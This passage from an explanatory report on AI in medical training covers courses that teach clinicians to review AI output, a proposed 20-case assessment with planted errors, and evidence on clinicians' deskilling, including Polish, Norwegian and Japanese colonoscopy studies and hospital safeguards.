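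The rule also can't apply to every task. A technician who scans lungs with AI guidance may never learn to do it without that guidance, so she should only have to show that she can do the rest of the job unaided. A physician should have to show many more unaided skills, because other people will rely on her to catch the software's mistakes.

Teachers may need training too, since students may well know the tools better than they do. Quinn cites a survey of 508 dental students in which 76% understood what AI is but only 35% understood its uses in dentistry. Quinn therefore suggests that students prepare AI-assisted diagnoses or treatment plans at home and then criticise them in class with a clinician. The teacher can be less skilled with AI than the students but must be able to recognise a plausible treatment plan that is wrong.

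### Whether training improves performance

Trainees have a strong reason to use AI whether or not anyone has taught them how. Raka and colleagues cite a study of AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the note. Clinicians who adopted them saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, while resident physicians saved 94 minutes. Yet of the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding, only two had publicly documented AI teaching in the core curriculum by May 2026. None of the curricula Raka and colleagues identified covered scribes.

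Evaluations of the courses that exist mostly measure satisfaction and confidence. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine residents at Mayo Clinic. The residents put the same invented case to AI tools of their choice and compared the answers. They then learned to rephrase a question to see whether the answer changes, check the answer against trusted sources, and consider whether it fits the patient. The share of residents who were confident that they could appraise AI output rose from 60% before the workshop to 80% afterwards, and the share who worried about inaccurate predictions rose from 70% to 89%.

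Confidence and caution rose together, which is encouraging because a course that raised only confidence could do harm. But nobody tested whether the residents could find a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether their new confidence is justified. The surveys were also anonymous, with 53 responses before the course and 44 after, so some of the change could reflect differences in who responded.

Cai and colleagues' pilot has the same limitation. They taught one of their five modules, on technical applications, to 28 people in a day. Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.0 out of 5 and their confidence at 3.6. These scores suggest that people would attend such a course, which is useful to know before building the other four modules, but they don't measure what anyone learned.

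Clinicians' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using decision-support software were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it didn't. Their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy. They were slightly more confident when using the software, but that difference could be due to chance.

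Warning people that AI makes mistakes may not change much either. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings did not meaningfully change how medical students used feedback labelled as coming from ChatGPT. The students already gave that feedback little weight, so a warning might still help people who trust AI too much.

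The trials of physicians with AI training don't show whether the training helps, because they had no untrained group for comparison. In one randomised trial, deliberate errors misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course, but they might have done even worse without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another randomised trial, with 60 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received the training.

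Nursing research has mostly examined instead whether AI can help to teach. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* reviews studies of AI tutors and simulations. Several of these studies relied on students' perceptions or short-term results. In one, a chatbot made students more interested but didn't significantly improve their knowledge, clinical reasoning or confidence. The trial closest to delegation is Almalki's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Adaptive Simulation Integrated With a Workforce Decision-Support System* (2026). It randomly assigned 130 final-year nursing students to AI-based leadership training or a control group, and assessors didn't know which group each student was in. This design is much stronger than a satisfaction survey, but leadership is broader than delegation. The training also combined adaptive scenarios with staffing software,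 so the trial can't show which of them made a difference.

No randomised trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared trained with untrained clinicians on catching AI errors or delegating to colleagues who use AI. Raka and colleagues also report that no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in AI-written notes they sign.

Such a trial would not be especially difficult. Suppose untrained residents catch half of planted errors and a course raises this to 65%. The trial would need about 170 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If each resident reviewed five errors, that would require 34 residents per group, or somewhat more because some residents are consistently better than others. Mayo had 72 eligible residents for its workshop.

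Researchers can already test some proposed teaching methods. Raka and colleagues suggest that trainees start with one obvious type of error and move on to subtle ones. Later, trainees would correct notes in which every fact is right but the emphasis is wrong, such as a note that mentions a minor rash before chest pain. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* (Colson and Ballard, 2026) offers a toolkit for checking an AI answer claim by claim. The toolkit should help trainees catch invented facts, but they would need separate practice in finding omissions.

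### A 20-case assessment

A simple way to test reviewing skill is to give a trainee 20 AI outputs, five of which contain a planted error. The outputs might be drafted replies to patients, each shown with the relevant part of the patient's record. Because the most dangerous AI errors tend to be omissions, at least three of the five should be omissions, such as a reply that doesn't tell a patient with signs of a blood clot to seek urgent care. The trainee shouldn't know how many errors there are, or she may stop looking after the fifth.

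She accepts or rejects each output, names any fault, and states how confident she is in her decision, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. A rejection counts as a catch only if she names the actual fault. The assessor then reports how many errors she caught, how many correct outputs she rejected, and whether her confidence matched her accuracy.

Three imaginary trainees show why the assessor shouldn't combine these results. To keep the arithmetic simple, each states one level of confidence for all her right decisions and one for all her wrong ones.

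| Result | Ana | Beth | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Overall mark | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Confidence when right | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Confidence when wrong | 95% | 75% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 75% | 82.5% |

All three got 15 of the 20 decisions right. But Ana accepted every draft, so she could have got the same mark without reading them. She isn't safe to review anything yet, and her high confidence means she is unlikely to ask for help. Beth caught every error but rejected a third of the good drafts, so she needs to learn what an acceptable reply looks like.

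The confidence scores also need careful interpretation. Beth looks perfectly calibrated because her average confidence equals her mark, but she is equally sure of every decision, so her confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones. Chloe is a little overconfident on average, but she has doubts about exactly the right cases. If she asked a colleague to check every decision on which she was less than 70% sure, the colleague would see all five of her mistakes.

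An overall mark becomes even more misleading at work, where errors are rarer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the trainees perform as they did in the test. Ana, who never checks, would get the highest mark by judging 98% of the drafts correctly, but all 20 wrong messages would reach patients. Chloe would judge about 80% correctly, letting eight wrong drafts through and rejecting 196 good ones. Beth would judge about 67% correctly, letting no wrong drafts through but rejecting about 327 good ones, which someone would then have to rewrite or review again.

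A real study shows the same problem with using a single mark. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025), final-year students at Imperial College London judged 10 exam answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong. On the median question, 61% of students correctly judged whether the answer was right, or 56% after the researchers excluded those who gave a vague or inaccurate reason. The median conceals a difference between right and wrong answers. On average, about 71% of students recognised a wrong answer as wrong, but only 57% recognised a right answer as right. These students were more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, so a course that only taught them to be suspicious might have made their judgement worse. The gap is only a rough estimate, because the questions differed in difficulty and the share of students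 who responded fell from 98% to about 60% during the session.

The pass mark should reflect what qualified people can do. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists reviewed 300 radiology reports, all containing errors, and correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors. Their task was harder than rejecting a draft because they had to identify each error's category. Even so, if trainees had to catch all five errors to pass, many of their supervisors would probably fail the same test. A hospital should give the test to some experienced staff first. It might still decide that anyone who misses a life-threatening error needs more supervision, regardless of their overall score.

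Five planted errors are also too few for a firm judgment. Chloe caught three, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. A single test is useful for deciding what to teach her next, but it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether she may work unsupervised.

The test also covers only one person working at a screen. To assess delegation, an assessor could have a technician hand over a scan to a physician by phone after the software has marked a poor clip as complete. The technician should mention the poor clip without being asked, and the physician should ask what nobody has checked. If neither does, both believe the scan is normal and the patient goes home, even though each might have passed the 20-case test.

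## Keeping the skills that delegation leaves unused

A nurse or doctor who passes a test of unaided skill this year may fail it in three years if software does the task in the meantime. This matters because clinicians who delegate a task to software still have to judge whether the software did it properly and do it themselves when the software fails.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this difficulty among people who supervise automated industrial processes. An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand makes few changes and brings the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing above and below the target. But physical skills fade without use. In a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic don't you think* (2018), Bainbridge warns that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced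 one. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to acting, and may not know what has been happening. If the software that tracks deterioration on a ward fails, a nurse can still take a pulse, but she hasn't been following the trends in her eight patients and has to work out whom to see first. A nurse who trained before the hospital bought the software has done this before, but one who qualified last year may not have.

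### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of such a loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

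Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

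| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed, but there were too few for this to be very reassuring.

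### Other explanations for the fall

The Polish study had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI, so it can't show what would have happened without it. If detection rates at such centres had fallen by five points that winter, the AI could explain only one point of the six-point drop. A larger American study did have a comparison group. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that didn't.

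The patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers could only partly check this, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, which could be regression towards the mean.

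In another trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients were the same and the doctors had become less careful only when the AI was off, the detection rate with it on should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, so something seems to have lowered detection with the AI on as well. Either the patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had started to look less carefully whether the AI was on or not.

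Even if the AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 28 years, so a lapse of attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Attention might return within days of removing the software, whereas a lost ability needs retraining. Sánchez calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

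### Later studies

No later study seems to have reproduced the fall, and two found no sign of one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them got better and three got worse. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was no real change from the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

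This design suits the question better because each doctor served as their own comparison over a longer period. For the experienced doctors, though, the plausible results range from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and they also had well over a year of extra practice, which could hide a loss.

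Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. That wouldn't explain the result from Japan. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners.

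*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The writers suspect that AI draws attention to trivial growths. The American study found no significant difference in cancers, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, it means a steady adenoma rate isn't proof of steady skill.

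Outside colonoscopy there is very little to go on. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, reviewed 22 articles on the subject, which were interviews, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Yet nearly 75% of clinicians in an industry survey worried about losing skills, according to AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

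Abdulnour and colleagues separate three problems that need different remedies. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use, so it threatens experienced staff. Never-skilling is the failure to learn an ability in the first place. It threatens students, trainees and anyone who starts a new role where the software is already in use. Mis-skilling is learning the software's errors as if they were correct. It mainly threatens learners, but also experienced clinicians working outside their field. The examples below are illustrations rather than findings.

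| Problem | Physician | Nurse | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Searches the bowel less thoroughly when the AI is off | Stops looking for early signs of illness and waits for the alert | Takes longer to find a heart view that used to be easy |
| Never-skilling | Has never listed possible diagnoses without a chatbot | Has never decided which of eight patients to see first | Has never judged whether a clip is good enough to use |
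| Mis-skilling | Leaves out advice on when to seek urgent care, because the drafts do | Treats new confusion as harmless if the risk score is low | Mistakes other bright streaks for B-lines, because the software marks them |

Someone who has lost a skill can probably regain it with some practice, but someone who never had it needs to be taught from the beginning. People with mis-skilling, who have learned the software's mistakes, would get worse with more practice on the same software. They need to compare their answers with a reliable result, such as a laboratory report or an expert's reading of the scan.

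None of the three is visible while the software is working. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports a warning from an editorial on the American study that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their weaknesses until they had to work without it. The Norwegian results are mildly encouraging, but every doctor in that trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so it didn't test people who learn with AI from their first day. For technicians who scan hearts, the British Society of Echocardiography's *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* describes "operator's dropout", in which people who don't have to stay actively involved come to rely on the AI too much. Nurses and technicians have been studied much less than endoscopists, although they are often at the bedside when a system fails.

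### Choosing which skills to keep

Not every lost skill matters. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMC that he can no longer read a map, "and that's fine." Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He recalls in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

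Some cases still need the open operation, however, so a hospital still needs somebody who can do it. The change also took 15 or 20 years, during which older surgeons who had the skill were still working. If a hospital lets a skill go before the software can deal with its own failures, it has nobody with that skill to step in when the software fails.

For each skill, a team can decide whether everyone should maintain it, only a few specialists should, or no one needs to. The choice depends on how often the software is unavailable or wrong, how quickly a person must take over, and whether reviewers need the skill to check the software's work. Everyone on the shift needs the skill if someone has to act within minutes, but a specialist on call may be enough if the patient can wait a few hours.

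Keeping a skill in a few people also gives each of them more practice. Suppose a hospital needs a certain operation done by hand 24 times a year. If 24 surgeons share the work, each does one a year, which is hardly enough to stay good at it. Four surgeons would do six each and could still cover nights and holidays.

The table applies the test to two skills, recognising when a patient is getting sicker and calculating kidney function by hand from a blood result, age, weight and sex.

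| Question | Recognising a patient who is getting sicker | Calculating kidney function by hand |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the software unavailable or wrong? | It misses some patients even when it is running | The arithmetic is almost never wrong, and any phone can do it in an outage |
| How quickly must someone take over? | Within minutes | Usually before the next dose, hours later |
| Do reviewers need the skill? | Yes, to check warnings and to notice patients who have none | No, but they need to check the date of the result and notice an implausible answer |
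| Decision | Keep it in everyone on the ward | Let it go |

The second example shows why a team should divide a skill into parts before delegating any of it. The physician who approved the enoxaparin overdose needed only to check the date of the result and know that failing kidneys change the dose, not to do the calculation. If the hospital had left all of "kidney dosing" to software, it would have lost the part of the skill that could have protected the patient.

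The case for keeping the skill of finding polyps without AI is less clear. If the equipment fails, most patients can come back another day, so urgency isn't a strong reason to keep it. But the AI can only mark what the camera shows, and the doctor decides where to point the camera. Skill in pointing the camera is worth keeping in every endoscopist, even if the AI eventually becomes better at spotting growths on the screen.

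When a hospital is unsure whether to maintain a skill, it is safer to keep a few people practiced in it. The hospital can drop the skill later, but it will have no one to teach it if everyone has lost it.

### What hospitals are doing

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that by late 2026 hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Banner Health, an American health system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Some health systems now design a way to switch a tool off before they launch it, according to *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). The switch is useful only if staff can still do the work without the tool.

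Other measures are still mostly recommendations. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling* suggests handling some cases manually and hiding the AI's output while clinicians make their own assessment. In a commentary on the Polish study, Omer Ahmad of University College London recommends performance monitoring and regular practice without AI (The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*). Wachter points to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months, and would like AI tools that sometimes test or coach the user instead of giving the answer.

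No trial seems to have tested whether any of these measures preserves clinicians' skills. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt the simplest one, regularly switching the AI off. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than a hospital would likely set aside for practice, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the AI caused that fall, regular work without it wasn't enough to prevent it. Practice sessions would probably need to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

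Sessions without AI also put patients at a disadvantage. If AI raises detection by four percentage points, as it did in the American study, then 100 colonoscopies without it would leave about four patients with adenomas that the doctor would have found with it. For scans and X-rays, a department can avoid this by having the clinician record a reading before the AI's result appears. This takes extra time, but the patient still benefits from the AI, and the clinician finds out straight away what they missed.

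These sessions can also measure skill, but rarely one person's. A doctor who finds adenomas in 13 of 50 colonoscopies without AI has a detection rate of 26%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 40%. Detecting a fall like the Polish one would take about 800 examinations without AI before its introduction and 800 after. A department could collect that many in a year or two, provided it starts before introducing AI. The veterans' health system has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will soon have few examinations without AI to compare unless it plans for them.

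Ward staff could practise with a silent trial that tests them rather than the software. For one afternoon, the deterioration software would keep running, but only a senior nurse in another room would see its warnings. The ward nurses would decide for themselves which patients to worry about and list their names. The senior nurse would step in at once if they overlooked someone in danger, and at the end of the shift they would all compare the list with the software's warnings.
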